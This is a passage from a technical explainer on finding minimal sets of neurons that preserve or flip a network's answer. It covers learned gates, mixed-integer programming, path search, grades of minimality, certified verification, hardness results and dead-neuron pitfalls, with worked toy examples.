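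The neurons with non-zero gates are A, B and C. This set is sufficient, with a margin of 1.5 at normal activations, but it is not minimal, because we could remove either A or B. If we keep only neurons with gates above 0.6, only C remains and the margin falls to −1.5. The threshold removes both A and B because they do the same job and split the credit for it, as they do with Shapley values.

C's gate of 1.5 is also a problem, because it runs C at one and a half times its normal activation on this input. If we cap the gates at 1, as Cao and colleagues do, C can no longer compensate for removing D, so D's gate stays close to 1 and all four neurons are selected. The objective is to preserve the whole margin, which takes more neurons than preserving only the answer.

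So the trained gates give only a candidate set. One more forward pass, with every gate rounded to 0 or 1, shows whether the set preserves the answer, and backward elimination can then remove the spare neurons. Khakzar and colleagues raised a different objection, that distillation guided routing may select neurons that were not active on the input.

Training can also produce different sets. Cao and colleagues trained a six-layer classifier on small photographs and extracted two sets of feature maps for one picture of a deer. The sets scored almost equally well on the objective, but each contained a different map that detects a deer's head.

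This was a problem for them because they wanted to compare the sets for different images, and two images might appear to use different neurons only because the search had found different duplicates. So they added a penalty on the distance between a new set of gates and those already found for the other images. The penalty makes the sets easier to compare, but it also creates some of the overlap between them, so the overlap isn't independent evidence that the network processes the images in the same way.

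### Gates that look for a flip

The methods so far use gates to find neurons to keep. In *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021) instead used gates to find small groups of neurons whose replacement changes the answer. They studied an LSTM, an older kind of language model that reads one word at a time and carries its state forward in a list of numbers. Their model had 1,300 of these numbers, called units.

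If h is the list of activations at some word, they replace it with

ĥ = (1 − g) ⊙ h + g ⊙ b,

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The gate g is 1 for a unit they overwrite and 0 for a unit they leave alone, and b holds the replacement values. They learn both g and b. Training minimises the probability of the word the model prefers divided by the probability of the alternative, such as "admires" instead of "admire". This ratio is e^m, so it falls below 1 exactly when the answer flips. A limit on the number of open gates keeps the group small, and another term discourages changes to the model's predictions elsewhere in the sentence.

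Gates of exactly 0 or 1 have no useful gradient, so De Cao and colleagues make each gate random during training. They draw a value from a smooth distribution between 0 and 1, stretch it to cover a slightly wider interval, and clip anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. Many draws then land on exactly 0 or 1, while the rest still supply a gradient. The resulting distribution, called the Hard Concrete distribution, avoids most of the rounding problem with L1 gates. Random draws could also help with backups, since some would silence A and B together and reveal their joint effect.

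Overwriting about five units only at the subject of the sentence changed the verb's grammatical number in 88.8% of cases. Overwriting about three units at every word changed it in 99.3%. In five newly trained models, overwriting only at the subject changed it in 88.7% of cases on average, with 4.7 units.

| Search | Limit on units | Answers flipped | Units used | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 5% | 100% | 20.0 | 5.2 hours |
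| REINFORCE | 2% | 87.6% | 6.0 | 3.6 hours |
| Hard Concrete gates | 2% | 92.3% | 4.3 | 0.5 hours |

REINFORCE, the alternative in the table, tries random sets of gates and makes the successful ones more likely. Exhaustive search was out of the question. There are about 1.2 × 10¹¹ groups of four among 1,300 units, and each would need its own training to find the replacement values. (De Cao and colleagues put the number of evaluations at more than 10¹², which fits a count that treats each ordering of the same four units as a separate group.)

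In 25 runs of the version that intervenes at every word, three units appeared every time, including one that earlier researchers had found by ablating units one at a time. Three others appeared in 32% to 56% of runs. One of these, unit 988, was also known from the earlier work, but a single run would more likely than not have missed it.

The learned replacements make these flips easier to achieve than ablation does. Unit 776, for example, is set to −1.00 to make the verb singular and to 0.52 to make it plural. Like patching, this supplies the wrong grammatical number as well as removing the right one, so the flips are better evidence that a few units can control the verb than that the model's ordinary answer depends on them. De Cao and colleagues also trained one set of gates for a whole collection of sentences, so they found groups of units for the task as a whole, and any single sentence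 might need fewer.

### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Programs called solvers rule out large groups of solutions at once and can prove that no solution is better than the one they found. To use a solver on a neural network, we have to write the network as a list of constraints. This is possible for ReLU networks because each neuron either outputs zero or passes its input through unchanged.

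Let y be the input to a ReLU neuron and h = max(0, y) its output. Suppose we know that y lies between L and U, and let z be 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. ElAraby, Wolf and Carvalho (2020), in *Identifying Critical Neurons in ANN Architectures using Mixed Integer Programming*, use the standard constraints:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ y
- h ≤ zU
- h ≤ y − (1 − z)L

If z = 1, the second and fourth constraints force h to equal y. If z = 0, the first and third force h to be 0. A wrong choice of z leads to a contradiction. For example, if y = 1.5 and z = 0, then h would have to be at least 1.5 and at most 0.

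ElAraby and colleagues then give each neuron an importance score s between 0 and 1, and replace y in the second and fourth constraints with y − (1 − s)·max(U, 0). At s = 1 the neuron behaves normally. Lowering s subtracts more and more from its input, until an active neuron contributes almost nothing. The solver chooses the scores for all the neurons at once, so it takes account of how a change in one layer affects the next. It minimises

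sparsity + λ · classification loss,

where the sparsity term falls as the scores fall, the loss measures how well the reduced network still gives the correct labels, and λ is usually 5. To stop the solver from pruning every layer equally hard, the sparsity term leaves out the layer with the lowest total.

The solver must represent every neuron separately for every image, so the problem grows quickly. ElAraby and colleagues solved it for fully connected networks with 400 hidden neurons and for LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, typically using ten images, one per class. For VGG-16, a much larger classifier, they had to attach a small auxiliary network to each layer and solve the layers separately, losing most of the benefit of considering them together.

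In a four-layer network trained on handwritten digits, removing 43% of the neurons, chosen by their scores, lowered accuracy only from 97.9% to 96.6%. Removing the same number at random lowered it to 77.1%, and removing the neurons with high scores lowered it to 50%. In VGG-16, 36% of the neurons were removed and every version was then briefly retrained, and the choice of neurons made little difference. Accuracy was 85.3% with the solver's choice, 85.0% with a random choice and 83.3% after removing the high scorers. The retraining probably repaired most of the damage, so these results are weak evidence about whether the method works at that scale.

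The proof of optimality is also of limited use, because it applies to the fractional scores and not to the final set of neurons. The researchers turn the scores into a set with a threshold of 0.1 to 0.3, chosen for each network, and the solver doesn't prove that this set is the smallest. The scores concern accuracy over a batch of images rather than a single prediction.

We could use the same constraints to answer the question about a single prediction. We would restrict s to 0 or 1, minimise the number of neurons with s = 1, and require the margin to stay at or above zero. For the four-neuron network, a solver would return one of the four sufficient pairs and prove that no single neuron is enough. It could also solve the problem for a small classifier, but modern language models have hundreds of thousands of neurons and operations that are much harder to write as linear constraints.

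### One neuron per layer

We can also shrink the search by considering only sets with a particular structure. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looks for a path with one neuron from each layer. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Its neurons are again the hidden units of its MLP blocks.

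The search is a form of forward selection. It starts at the first layer with an empty path, tries each neuron in the layer, adds the one that gives the path the highest joint score, and moves on to the next layer. The score is a form of integrated gradients in which the activations of the neurons on the path move from zero to their normal values in 20 steps while the rest of the network runs normally.

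As printed, though, the formula multiplies the sum of the path's activations by the sum of its gradients. Ordinary integrated gradients multiplies each activation by its own gradient, so its score equals the change in the output, but the printed score doesn't have to. For the largest model it was 1.009, even though the output is a probability and can't change by more than 1. If the code follows the formula, a neuron with a large activation and no effect could raise the score of a path that already has some influence, the same kind of error as with the ball detector.

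Scoring every neuron separately in a model with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons would take 12 × 3,072 × 20 = 737,280 forward and backward passes per image. Wang and colleagues report that an experiment on a standard set of 50,000 images takes 10 to 20 hours, so their code presumably computes many scores from each pass.

They tested the paths by setting the chosen neurons to zero and measuring the change in accuracy. They compared these paths with ones made of the most active neuron in each layer, and with ones found by an earlier method, Influence Pattern. That method also builds a path greedily, but it follows gradients from the input.

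| Model | Neurons on the path | Most active neurons | Influence Pattern | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 12 | +0.07 | −0.50 | −2.40 |
| ViT-B-32 | 12 | −0.15 | −1.24 | −3.81 |
| ViT-L-32 | 24 | +0.16 | −1.41 | −5.28 |
| MAE-B-16 | 12 | −2.80 | −15.67 | −26.50 |

*Change in accuracy, in percentage points, after setting the path's neurons to zero.*

The joint score finds more influential neurons than the other two methods in every model, so it is a useful guide even if the formula has faults. But accuracy fell by only 2 to 5 points in the three ViT models, so for most images the path is probably not a flipping set. Accuracy fell much more in MAE-B-16, which has almost the same architecture but learned by filling in hidden parts of pictures. This suggests that training affects how much a model depends on a few neurons.

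Wang and colleagues also tested whether such neurons are enough. For each class, they kept the neurons that appeared most often on its paths and zeroed some or all of the others. Keeping five per layer gave the best accuracy, and keeping more made it worse. They conclude that most of the other neurons are redundant or even harmful. Another possible explanation is that the choice of neurons revealed part of the answer, since the description suggests that the neurons kept for each image were those of its true class.

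Restricting the search to one neuron per layer is convenient, but a layer may have several critical neurons or none. Suppose A and B are in the first layer of the four-neuron network and C and D are in the second. A and B both score zero, so the algorithm picks neither, and the path consists of C alone. Removing C leaves a margin of 0.5, and keeping only C gives a margin of −1.5.

### Choosing a method

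These searches work best in combination. For a question like the one about *The Lion King*, a sensible plan is to reduce the model's neurons to a few hundred with trained gates or a gradient ranking, cut those to about a dozen by backward elimination, and then test every subset of those. The early stages can still discard one of a pair of neurons that back each other up, so they are worth repeating from different starting points. Every method that relies on gradients or fractional gates also needs a final run with the chosen neurons fully kept or fully removed.

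| Method | Practical size | Question it suits | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | About 20 neurons, or more if the set is very small | All the smallest sets for one prediction | Up to 2ⁿ forward passes | Misses anything outside the pool |
| Forward selection | Hundreds to thousands | A small sufficient set | About nk forward passes for k neurons | Overlooks neurons that work only together |
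| Backward elimination | Hundreds | A sufficient set with few spare neurons | Up to n²/2 forward passes | Depends on which backup goes first |
| Greedy removal | Hundreds to thousands | A small flipping set | About nk forward passes for k neurons | Overlooks neurons that back each other up |
| Quadratic relaxation | Large image classifiers | A quick view of the feature maps behind one image | One forward and one backward pass, plus a small optimisation per layer | Drops both of two backups |
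| Learned gates | Whole networks | A sufficient or flipping set for one input or a task | Repeated forward and backward passes during training | Fractional gates, and different sets on different runs |
| Mixed-integer programming | Hundreds of ReLU neurons | A provably smallest set, if the scores can only be 0 or 1 | Exponential in the worst case | Too slow for large networks |
| Path search | Vision transformers with tens of thousands of neurons | Influential neurons at every depth | Up to 20 forward and backward passes per neuron | The path may neither suffice nor flip the answer |

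## Checking how close a set is to the smallest possible

Being unable to remove any single neuron from a set is weak evidence that the set is as small as possible, because we may still be able to remove several together. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Itamar Hadad, Guy Katz and Shahaf Bassan define four grades of minimality and work out how many tests each one requires. For small image networks, they also prove that some sets remain valid over a continuous range of inputs or replacement values.

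### Four grades of minimality

Each grade starts from a test that a set of neurons either passes or fails. Here the test is whether the set is sufficient. A set that passes is:

- quasi-minimal if it contains at least one neuron whose removal makes it fail;
- locally minimal if removing any single neuron makes it fail;
- subset-minimal if none of its proper subsets passes, which is the usual meaning of "minimal";
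- cardinally minimal if no set in the network with fewer neurons passes.

Hadad and colleagues illustrate the grades with a circuit of six components, each of which outputs 0 or 1. The circuit combines them with XOR (written ⊕), which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. From two inputs, x₁ and x₂, the components compute

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = 0.

Two equal values cancel under XOR, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the output is always x₂. A subset passes if it also gives x₂ for every input.

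| Set | Highest grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| All six | Quasi-minimal | Dropping v₁ changes the output, but dropping v₆ does not |
| {v₁, v₂, v₃} | Locally minimal | Dropping any one changes the output, but dropping v₂ and v₃ together does not |
| {v₂, v₄} | Subset-minimal | x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂, and neither component gives x₂ alone |
| {v₁} | Cardinally minimal | One component is enough |

(The paper's own quasi-minimal example is {v₁, …, v₅}, which it describes as meeting no stricter grade. But dropping any one of those five changes the output, so the set is locally minimal too.)

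The problem with {v₁, v₂, v₃} can also arise with ordinary neurons, if two cancel each other and a third produces the output.

### How many tests each grade takes

The method that needs the fewest tests, from Adolfi and colleagues, is a binary search that reaches only the lowest grade. We put the neurons in some order and remove the first half. If the remaining neurons pass, we remove more, and if they fail, we restore some, halving the range of possible cut-off points each time. The search ends when it finds a j where the remaining neurons pass with the first j removed but fail with the first j + 1 removed. This takes about log₂ n tests for n neurons, or 19 for all the MLP neurons of Qwen3-8B. With the four neurons in the order A, B, C, D, it takes two tests and returns {B, C, D}, which still contains a neuron that could be removed.

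Finding a locally minimal set takes more work. Backward elimination in a fixed order tries each neuron once and removes it if the remaining neurons still pass the test. But a neuron that was necessary early in the sweep may become unnecessary later, so we repeat the sweep until it removes nothing. In the worst case each sweep removes only one neuron, for a total of n(n + 1)/2 tests, or about 98 billion for Qwen3-8B.

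To confirm that a set of k neurons is subset-minimal, we generally have to test all its proper subsets, which takes about a million tests for 20 neurons. If the test is monotone, meaning that a set that passes still passes when we add neurons to it, a single pass of backward elimination finds a subset-minimal set with only n tests.

To see why, suppose the pass keeps a neuron because the current set fails without it. Later steps only remove neurons, so any part of the final set that lacks this neuron is contained in the set that failed. If that part passed, the larger set would also have passed by monotonicity, so the part must fail. The four-neuron network is monotone, and one pass in the order A, B, C, D removes A and C and returns {B, D}.

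A subset-minimal set can still be larger than the smallest possible set. If we split D into three neurons that each add a third as much, the same pass returns B and two of the new neurons, although B and C would be enough. An exhaustive search would find a cardinally minimal set, but it can take up to 2ⁿ tests for n neurons.

### Sufficient sets and blocking sets

When the test is monotone, it is often faster to find the smallest set by starting from blocking sets. A blocking set is a group that is necessary in the stronger sense, meaning that once it is removed, no subset of the remaining neurons is sufficient. With a monotone test, blocking sets are the same as flipping sets, so one ablation is enough to tell whether a group is blocking.

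In the four-neuron network, the minimal flipping sets are {A, B} and {C, D}, and every minimal sufficient set contains one neuron from each. A hitting set for a list of sets shares at least one neuron with every set on the list. Hadad and colleagues prove that, for a monotone test, a smallest hitting set for all the blocking sets is a smallest sufficient set. Likewise, a smallest hitting set for all the sufficient sets is a smallest blocking set.

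To prove the first claim, suppose first that H hits every flipping set. The neurons outside H cannot form a flipping set, because H would not hit it. Removing them therefore leaves the answer unchanged, so H is sufficient. Conversely, suppose a sufficient set S misses some flipping set F. Then S is part of the network that remains after we remove F. By monotonicity that remainder must pass, which contradicts F being a flipping set. The sufficient sets are therefore exactly the hitting sets, so a smallest hitting set is also a smallest sufficient set.

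This leads to a search in three steps:

1. Remove every single neuron, then every pair, then every group of three, and so on, and list the groups whose removal makes the network fail. Skip any group that contains one already on the list.
2. After each size, use a solver to find the smallest hitting set for the list so far.
3. Test that hitting set. If it passes, it is a smallest sufficient set. If it fails, go on to larger groups.

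A hitting set that fails the test still gives a lower bound on size, because every sufficient set must hit everything on the list and so cannot be smaller. In the four-neuron network, removing single neurons adds nothing to the list, and removing pairs adds {A, B} and {C, D}. The solver then returns a hitting set such as {A, C}, which passes with a margin of 1.5. No single neuron is enough, because none belongs to both pairs.

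The search is efficient when the blocking sets are small, even if the sufficient sets are large. For example, a network of 34 neurons has 6,579 groups of one to three neurons but about 17 billion subsets in total. Finding a smallest hitting set is itself a hard problem, although modern solvers often handle it quickly.

### When adding a neuron makes the set fail

All of this depends on monotonicity. Suppose we add a neuron E that subtracts 1 from the margin:

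m = 3·min(1, A + B) + 2C + D − E − 3.5.

Keeping {A, D} gives a margin of 0.5, but adding E lowers it to −0.5, so the larger set is not sufficient. The full network has a margin of 1.5, and removing C alone now lowers it to −0.5. The minimal flipping sets are {C} and {A, B}, but {A, D} is sufficient without C. The hitting-set search returns {A, C} or {B, C} and never finds {A, D} or {B, D}.

The hitting sets here at least have the right size, but in other networks even the lower bound is wrong. With m = 2P + 2Q − 2R − 1, removing either P or Q flips the answer, so the smallest hitting set is {P, Q}. This gives a lower bound of two, but P alone is sufficient. Only the first half of the proof holds without monotonicity, so a set that hits every flipping set is still sufficient but may be larger than necessary.

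Hadad and colleagues restore monotonicity by requiring a set to pass for every value the excluded neurons could take, not just one replacement. Suppose each excluded neuron in the five-neuron network can take any value from 0 to 1. {A, D} now fails because E could be 1, while {A, C} passes with a worst-case margin of 0.5. Adding a neuron to a passing set fixes that neuron at its own value. The original set already passes with the neuron at that value, so the larger set passes too.

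Their proof requires that the replacement values come from a range of inputs that includes all the inputs under test, and that any mixture of permitted values is also permitted. The second condition holds in this example because each neuron varies independently. It often fails in a real network because, as Grant and colleagues proved, mixing values from different inputs can take the activations outside their natural range.

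### Proving a result over a whole range

Hadad and colleagues use a verifier called α,β-CROWN because no number of forward passes can cover a continuous range. A verifier calculates bounds on a network's outputs for a whole region of inputs. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, it splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again. It ends with a proof, a counterexample or a timeout.

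Verifiers usually check one network at a time, but here they must compare a reduced network with the full one. The researchers therefore combine the two into a single network with both sets of outputs, which they call a siamese encoding. The verifier then has to prove that the two logits for the correct class never differ by more than a tolerance δ. The researchers apply this method to two properties.

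For input robustness, both halves receive the same image, and the excluded neurons in the reduced half stay at zero. The proof covers every image in which each pixel differs from the original by at most ε.

For patching robustness, the reduced half receives the original image, and the full half receives any image within ε of it. Extra connections copy the excluded neurons' activations from the full half into the reduced half, so the proof covers every replacement value that such an image could produce. To prove both properties together, the researchers use three copies of the network.

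They tested four small networks. Three are classifiers, one each for handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and everyday objects (CIFAR-10). The fourth, TaxiNet, estimates a control value from runway images. They selected individual neurons in the MNIST network and whole filters in the others. For each group of three images, they ran two versions of backward elimination, each a single pass. One used the verifier at every step, and the other used ordinary forward passes on those images. They then used the verifier to check whether the sets from the forward-pass version were robust to small changes in the input.

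| Network | Units | Ordinary search: mean size | Ordinary search: share robust | Certified search: mean size | Certified search: mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

(The paper also gives the MNIST total as 31, but the network's layers of 13, 11 and 10 neurons add up to 34.)

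All the certified sets are robust because robustness was the condition for accepting them. The ordinary sets pass on the images used to find them, but for most of these sets the verifier finds a tiny change to an image that moves the reduced network's output more than δ away from the full network's. The ordinary search takes less than a third of a second on average, and the certified search takes much longer.

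On MNIST, the certified set contains most of the ordinary one. On average, it adds 4.1 neurons and lacks only 0.8 of the ordinary set's neurons. In one CIFAR-10 example, a photograph of a bird, the certified set kept an extra first-layer filter that responded strongly to the lower part of the picture, where most of the perturbation was. The extra units may help keep the output stable, though a single picture is weak evidence for this.

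The size of a certified set also depends on the range it has to cover. Increasing ε on MNIST from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the average size from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 34 neurons. The criterion matters too. Limiting the change in one logit does not guarantee that the answer stays the same, because another answer's logit can also change. When the reduced network instead had to preserve at least half the original margin over the runner-up, the ordinary sets averaged 5.2 neurons and 73% were robust, while the certified sets averaged 12.0 neurons, more than twice as many.

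For patching robustness, the verifier confirmed 38% to 58% of the sets found with zero ablation and 33% to 63% of those found with mean ablation. These figures exclude cases where the verifier timed out, which were 31% of the total for CIFAR-10. The certified MNIST sets were smaller than the others, averaging 17.0 neurons, compared with 20.0 for zero ablation. This makes sense because the replacement values come from nearly identical images. The excluded neurons keep most of their information about the image, so the prediction depends less on the selected neurons alone. With ε halved to 0.005, the certified sets shrank to 11.3 neurons.

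For the hitting-set search, the researchers required both kinds of robustness on 50 MNIST images and tested blocking sets of up to three neurons. In some runs, a single pass of backward elimination had already reached the lower bound, so its set was provably the smallest if the test is monotone. No set was smaller than the bound, which is consistent with monotonicity. But each test took all its replacement values from one altered image at a time, so the condition about mixtures may not hold, and the proof may not apply. The researchers excluded one run from the results because its test was so lenient that the network passed with every neuron excluded, which produced an empty set.

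Timeouts weaken the guarantee further. If the verifier times out before showing whether a neuron is safe to remove, the search presumably keeps it. The final set is still robust, but it may contain neurons that the search would have removed with a better verifier.

### Why no fast method is known to work on every network

Even if each test were nearly instant, there would be too many sets to try. Adolfi and colleagues asked whether a cleverer search could avoid trying them all. They studied feed-forward ReLU networks with yes-or-no outputs, in which removing a neuron deletes its contribution.

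Deciding whether such a network has a sufficient set of at most u neurons for a given input is NP-complete. We can check a proposed set quickly, but a method that always found one quickly could also be used to quickly solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

The proof turns a known hard problem into a neural network. Given a group of people, some of whom know each other, the problem is to decide whether there are k people who all know one another. The network has one neuron for each person and one for each pair who know each other. A pair's neuron is active only if both people's neurons are present, and the output is "yes" only if at least k(k − 1)/2 pair neurons are active. For k = 3, a sufficient set needs at least eight neurons: three for people, three for pairs, the input and the output. It can be that small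 only if three people all know one another, so any fast method for finding the smallest sufficient set would also solve the original problem quickly.

This network has only four layers, so making a network shallow does not remove the difficulty. Related problems vary a good deal:

| Problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Find a quasi-minimal sufficient set for one input | Fast (polynomial time) |
| Find a sufficient set of limited size for one input | NP-complete |
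| Find a flipping set of limited size for one input | NP-complete |
| Find a sufficient set of limited size that works for every input | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, a class believed to be harder than NP |
| Count the sufficient sets for one input | #P-complete, the counting version of NP |
| Find a subset-minimal sufficient set of any size for one input | Unknown |

For problems with one input, researchers can use solvers that do well on many NP-complete problems. A set that works for every input is harder to find, since even checking a proposed set requires ruling out failure on every possible input. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why circuits that match a model on a test set often fail on other inputs. They also rule out several kinds of guaranteed approximation, such as a fast method that always comes within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest set.

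Checking whether removing any group of up to k neurons flips the answer is manageable when the neurons come from a small candidate pool. The computation required can grow exponentially with the size of the pool, but it grows only moderately with the size of the network. This is why Yavuz could test every subset of 12 neurons inside a language model.

The result for models of biological circuits is stronger, but it depends on a different assumption. Sharma and Srivastava (2020), in *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits*, studied networks with loops, in which each neuron is on or off at each time step depending on the neurons connected to it. The behaviour they considered is whether the output neuron ever switches on. They call a group of neurons vital if it shares a neuron with every set that can produce the behaviour, so vital sets are blocking sets.

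They proved that finding all the individually vital neurons and finding a smallest sufficient set are both PSPACE-hard. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and it includes all of NP. The results hold even if each neuron has at most six connections and all the weights are small.

The difficulty comes from loops. A circuit with loops can go through 2ⁿ states before its output switches on, so even predicting what the intact circuit will do is PSPACE-hard. A feed-forward network finishes in one pass, and we can find all its individually necessary neurons with one more pass per neuron. The PSPACE result therefore doesn't apply to an image classifier or to a language model's choice of a single next token.

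Hardness results like these concern the worst case. If the standard conjectures are right, every fast method fails on some networks, so a researcher who claims to have found the smallest set needs a proof for that particular network. But the search may still be easy in a given trained network, since training may never produce anything like the network of acquaintances. Adolfi and colleagues doubt that trained networks are easy cases, because existing methods often return circuits that disagree with one another or don't reproduce the model's behaviour. This evidence is only indirect, since a poor method can fail on an easy problem. Redundancy could make the search easier by providing many sufficient sets, but each would be a competing explanation of the answer.

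### Minimal activation patterns

Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, run a similar search without ablating anything. They describe each ReLU neuron as active, inactive or unspecified, and call the full description a neural activation pattern. If a verifier proves that every input matching the pattern belongs to a certain class, the pattern is a valid specification for that class. They aim to specify as few neurons as possible.

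Their basic method starts with a pattern that specifies many neurons and drops them from the pattern one at a time, keeping each change only if the verifier can still prove the result. Specifying another neuron never adds matching inputs, so a proof for a shorter pattern also covers any longer pattern that contains it. The test is therefore monotone, and one pass gives a subset-minimal pattern if the verifier always returns an answer. A second method uses random sampling to reduce the number of proofs. A third estimates the essential neurons from adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to change the network's answer) and calls the verifier only at the end.

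One test case was a drone collision-avoidance network that gives advice such as "weak left". In a two-dimensional slice of its inputs, a pattern learned from the whole "weak left" region covered 26.4% of that region. Removing unnecessary neurons from the pattern raised the coverage to 32.4%. Shorter patterns can therefore be more useful as well as easier to read, because the proof applies to more inputs. The image classifier VGG-19 was too large for the verifier, so Geng and colleagues could only estimate which of its neurons were essential.

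A minimal pattern is not a sufficient set, because the unspecified neurons still run normally. It can also include neurons that must be inactive. Setting such a neuron to zero has no effect on any matching input, so zero ablation would never identify it as critical, even though the proof depends on it being inactive.

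## Checking that the selected neurons were active on the input

A sufficient set can include a neuron that was inactive when the network produced its answer. Khakzar and colleagues call a ReLU neuron dead on an input if its activation there is zero. Removing other neurons can activate a dead neuron. If that neuron then contributes to reproducing the answer, the remaining neurons are computing the answer in a way that the intact network did not.

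Three neurons are enough to show this. Let x₁ and x₂ each have an activation of 1, and let both feed a neuron in a later layer:

h = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂).

The input to h is 1 − 2 = −1, so h is dead. Ablating x₂ raises the input to 1, and h switches on with an activation of 1. Now let the margin be

m = 2x₂ + 2h − 1.

The intact network has a margin of 1, and x₂ supplies all the support for the answer. Keeping only x₂ preserves this margin. Keeping only x₁ and h also preserves it, because h switches on when x₂ is removed. Both sets are minimal, but {x₁, h} depends on h, which contributed nothing to the original answer.

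### A pruning algorithm built to mislead

Khakzar and colleagues wrote a greedy algorithm that finds such sets on purpose. It repeats two steps until few enough neurons remain:

1. Compute the size of the gradient score for every neuron.
2. Remove the neurons with the lowest scores, but skip any neuron whose score is exactly zero.

The algorithm keeps dead neurons, whose scores are zero, and removes weak but active ones, whereas an ordinary greedy search would remove the dead neurons first. Removing active neurons changes the inputs to later layers and can activate dead neurons. In the three-neuron network, x₂ scores 2, while x₁ and h score zero because h is off and x₁ affects the margin only through h. The algorithm therefore removes x₂ and returns {x₁, h}.

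This proves that some solutions to the objective, which is to match the original output with a limited number of neurons, are unrelated to how the network processed the input. A search based only on the output cannot distinguish them from the others. The algorithm can't show how often a search not designed to find such solutions would return one.

The researchers compared several methods on the image classifier VGG-16, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and keeping 10% of the neurons. About 69% of the neurons kept by the misleading algorithm had been inactive in the intact network. The researchers do not report how closely the reduced network's output matched the original, so the figure is best read as a measure of how far such a search can stray from the neurons that were active.

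The result for distillation guided routing, which trains gates to preserve the output, is more worrying because the method was not designed to fail. Even when every gate started at 1, about 8% of the neurons it kept had been dead in the original network. When the gates started at random values between 0 and 1, the selected sets matched the originally active neurons even less closely. This is probably because random gates disturb the network before training begins, so some dead neurons become active immediately. When all the gates start at 1, a dead neuron's gate has no effect on the output at first, and the size penalty can shrink it.

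Khakzar and colleagues also measured the overlap between selected sets by dividing the number of neurons two sets share by the number in at least one of them. When the gates in distillation guided routing started at 1, its sets overlapped well with those from their own method, described below. The overlap was much smaller when the gates started at random values. On their poster for the paper, Khakzar and colleagues report that the sets from different pruning methods do not overlap, and conclude that many sets satisfy the objective.

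To see what a selected set of neurons encodes, they generated an image that maximises the network's response when only those neurons can operate. For a photograph of figs, the image from the full network showed features typical of the class "fig". Restricting the network to the neurons active on the photograph produced an image close to the photograph. With only the 2% of neurons selected by their own method, the image showed just the figs. The pruned sets produced something like noise, except for the set from distillation guided routing with gates initialised at 1.

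They then looked at the top neuron each method selected in the last convolutional layer for a photograph of a bird. The neuron selected by their method responded to the bird's eye, and the one selected with gates started at 1 responded to feathers. The neurons selected by the other pruning methods had no visible connection to the picture.

The images are persuasive evidence of whether a set of neurons carries information from the photograph, but they don't show that the label depends on that information. The choice of neurons itself contains information about the picture, since the active neurons alone are enough to reconstruct most of the picture.

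### Selecting by contribution

The remedy is to rank neurons by their contribution to the response and keep the highest-ranked ones. Khakzar and colleagues tried ranking by the size of the gradient score and by integrated gradients, computed in 50 steps from a baseline of zero. Both scores are multiplied by the neuron's activation, so a dead neuron scores zero and is excluded whenever the cut-off is above zero. In the three-neuron network, both methods give x₂ a score of 2 and h a score of 0.

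They also prove that a dead neuron has a Shapley value of zero, because replacing an activation of zero with zero changes nothing, whichever other neurons in the layer are present. But the proof covers only groups within one layer. Suppose we ablate x₁, x₂ and h, then restore them in a random order. In one of the six orders (x₁, h, x₂), restoring h raises the margin by 2, so its Shapley value is 1/3. Shapley values computed across layers can therefore be positive for a neuron that was dead on the input.

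Excluding dead neurons doesn't make a set sufficient. For example, C and D fail in the four-neuron network even though every neuron there is active. Excluding dead neurons also doesn't ensure that the kept neurons behave as they do in the intact network. A neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ − ½x₂) has an activation of 0.5 in the intact network when x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and this rises to 1 when ablation sets x₂ to zero. The neuron passes the dead-neuron test, although the ablation caused half of its new activation.

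### From neurons to pixels

Khakzar and colleagues used the selected neurons to find out which parts of the image mattered. They fixed every other neuron at its original activation, so small changes to the image could affect the output only through the selected neurons. Unlike in a keep test, the output on the original image stayed the same whichever neurons they selected.

They prove that this simplified network is exactly linear within some distance of the image, provided that every selected neuron is active. A ReLU network stays linear until one of its neurons switches on or off. If z is the input to a neuron and ∇z is the gradient of z with respect to the pixels, the boundary where the neuron switches is at a distance of

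|z| / ‖∇z‖.

For example, a neuron with an input of 0.6 and a gradient of length 2 switches off at a distance of 0.3. The selected neurons all have positive inputs, so these distances are all positive, and the smallest is the radius. Selecting neurons by contribution guarantees positive inputs, but a pruned set that contains dead neurons may not meet this condition.

The theorem is weaker than it may sound because it sets no lower limit on the radius, which could be tiny. The full network is also linear in some small region around an image, unless one of its neurons has an input of exactly zero.

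Within the linear region, the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel is constant. Khakzar and colleagues call the map of these gradients the pathway gradient and use it to explain the prediction. As they keep fewer neurons, the map highlights fewer features of the image.

They first checked that the maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the weights of ResNet-50 with random numbers, one layer at a time from the last to the first, and compared the maps before and after. Some popular methods, such as guided backpropagation, produce nearly the same map for a randomised network, so their maps cannot be explaining the trained network. The pathway gradient maps changed, so that method passed the check.

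The remove-and-retrain test deleted the pixels that each method ranked highest, trained a new network on the damaged images, and measured its accuracy. If accuracy hardly falls, the method did not find the informative pixels. Another test deleted the lowest-ranked pixels first, without retraining, and measured how much the output changed. Lower scores are better in both tests.

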